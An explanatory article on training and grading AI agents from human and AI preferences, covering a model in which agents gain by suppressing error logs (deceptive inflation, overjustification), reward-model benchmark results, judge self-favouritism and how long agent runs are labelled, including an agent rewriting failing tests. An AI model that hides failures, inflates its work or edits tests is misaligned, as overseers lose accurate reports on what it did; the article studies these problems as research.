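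More generally, let h be the extra penalty for hiding an error. In this example, hiding pays whenever the annotator's suspicion of a silent log is below

5 / (5 + h)

With h = 1, training stops rewarding concealment only if the annotator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. In simulations of this small example, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the predicted point.

If annotators distrust silence, an agent can also gain by producing long logs that nobody wants, just to prove it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. When an agent gains by making its work look better than it is, they call that deceptive inflation. They prove that if training on such preferences selects a policy that isn't the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same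 log.

### Would comparison expose the hidden failure?

This problem depends more on what the annotator can see than on whether they compare runs or score them separately. The annotators in Lang and colleagues' model already compare runs, so comparison alone doesn't solve it. Separate scores wouldn't solve it either, because the annotator would give the hidden failure −2 and the visible one −4.

The model leaves out one possible benefit of comparison because it assumes that the annotator judges each run only by its own log, when other runs can contain useful clues. Suppose the annotator thinks an agent is twice as likely to suppress errors as to stop early, and expects half of installations to work. Half of the suppressed installations would then have logged a success, so if a log shows neither a success nor an error, the annotator would put the chance of suppression at 50%. If seven other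 logs show that CUDA always fails on this machine, that chance rises to 67%, which is still below the 83% needed to remove the agent's advantage from hiding errors. Seeing the agent's command would show whether it suppressed them.

When two courses of action always produce identical records, the preferences contain only their average value, so more comparisons of the same logs wouldn't help. Lang and colleagues got better results by building the annotator's beliefs into the learning method, which found the best policy in three of four test cases, one of them by luck. Ordinary training found it in none. But the method requires a description of annotators' beliefs about what they can't see, which a developer would rarely have. It would be more practical to record what each annotator saw and have someone check some runs against the full record.

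### Learning from pairs, scoring one at a time

A reward model trained on comparisons can still grade answers one at a time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models already do this, but they produce only a number. *IRPM* trains a language model to write a critique of a single answer and then score the answer. For each preference pair in the training data, the model scores each answer four times without access to the other. A score for the preferred answer gets a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the rejected answer's scores. GRPO then reinforces the critiques that led to scores with high rewards.

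Song and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same 21,000 pairs, all starting from the same 32-billion-parameter language model.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, number only | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| IRPM, critique and score for one answer | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| Direct comparison of two answers | 84.3% | 71.1% |

IRPM beat the ordinary reward model on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Direct comparison beat IRPM on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small changes in content. IRPM did better than direct comparison on JudgeBench, but that lead could be chance because the test has only 350 pairs. Part of IRPM's disadvantage came from ties, which occurred in 8.2% of pairs across the benchmarks. Averaging eight scores per answer cut ties to 0.5% and raised accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% achieved by the best model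 that compares answers directly.

IRPM's main advantage is that it needs less computation. For a group of eight answers, it needs eight judgments, while a method that compares each answer with four others needs 32. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than another reward model that compares answers, but it saved 61 hours when used to train a chatbot.

When Song and colleagues rewarded the model for the size of the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, the scores moved to the extremes and training collapsed. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, saw the same tendency in a reward model for images. A Bradley–Terry reward keeps growing as the gap widens, even when the order is already right, so they stopped rewarding wider gaps once the scores were far enough apart. Their model was also trained on about 48,000 examples with expert-checked scores before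 it was trained on preference pairs, which gave its scale a meaning that preferences alone couldn't have provided.

IRPM has no such anchor. Its training rewards only the order of answers to the same prompt, so a score of 7 might indicate acceptable work on one task and not on another. It does have an advantage over a win rate, because a run's score doesn't change when other runs join the group. But a judge that reads one run at a time can't detect contradictions between runs. Song and colleagues also left out training examples longer than 3,072 tokens, so their results may not carry over to agent runs many times that length.

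### How researchers label long runs now

Recent projects rarely ask people to read two long runs and pick one. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation of long coding runs as exhausting and error-prone. In its system, which a company uses to test its coding assistant every night, an AI judge first reviews each run alone on points such as tool use and following instructions. The judge then receives a second prompt containing both runs and both reviews, and compares the runs one point at a time, mainly using the reviews. Severity in the comparison is relative, so two agents that fail identically get a tie, but the separate reviews still record that both failed.

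AI annotators can favour runs from their own model family. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged runs by both models, they chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge favoured the run from its own model family, and in 5% each favoured the other's. Podivilov and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when the judges compared how pleasant the agents were to work with.

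Researchers who need reliable labels from people often ask them to grade each run alone. For *OSReward* (2026), three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action in a run before marking it pass or fail, and two senior reviewers discussed any run on which the three disagreed. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on long command-line runs, then two people checked each complete run and decided the labels. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, but starting from the same draft may have made their answers more alike.

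Wang and colleagues built pairs of runs from AI judges' separate scores, then kept a pair only if a direct comparison gave the same winner. Two people who compared a sample of the pairs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 for complex planning and 0.86 for safety. But the filter removes pairs where the scores and the direct comparison disagree, so agreement on an ordinary sample of runs would probably be lower. The AI judges they tested on the finished pairs did much worse on long runs than on short ones.

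Another approach compares short parts of runs, like the clips used in 2017. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), each pair consists of two possible next steps, each about 70 tokens long, after a shared history that averages 3,340 tokens. An annotator reads about 3,500 tokens per pair, compared with 230,000 for two whole runs of average length in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), an AI judge compares two continuations that start from the same conversation and files, and must call a tie unless one shows better progress.

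Short continuations make the cause of a difference easier to find, but anything that happened before the split affects both equally. If the agent cheated by rewriting the failing tests before the split, both continuations start with the rewritten tests, and the preference between them can't penalize the cheating. The shared history therefore needs its own conduct label.
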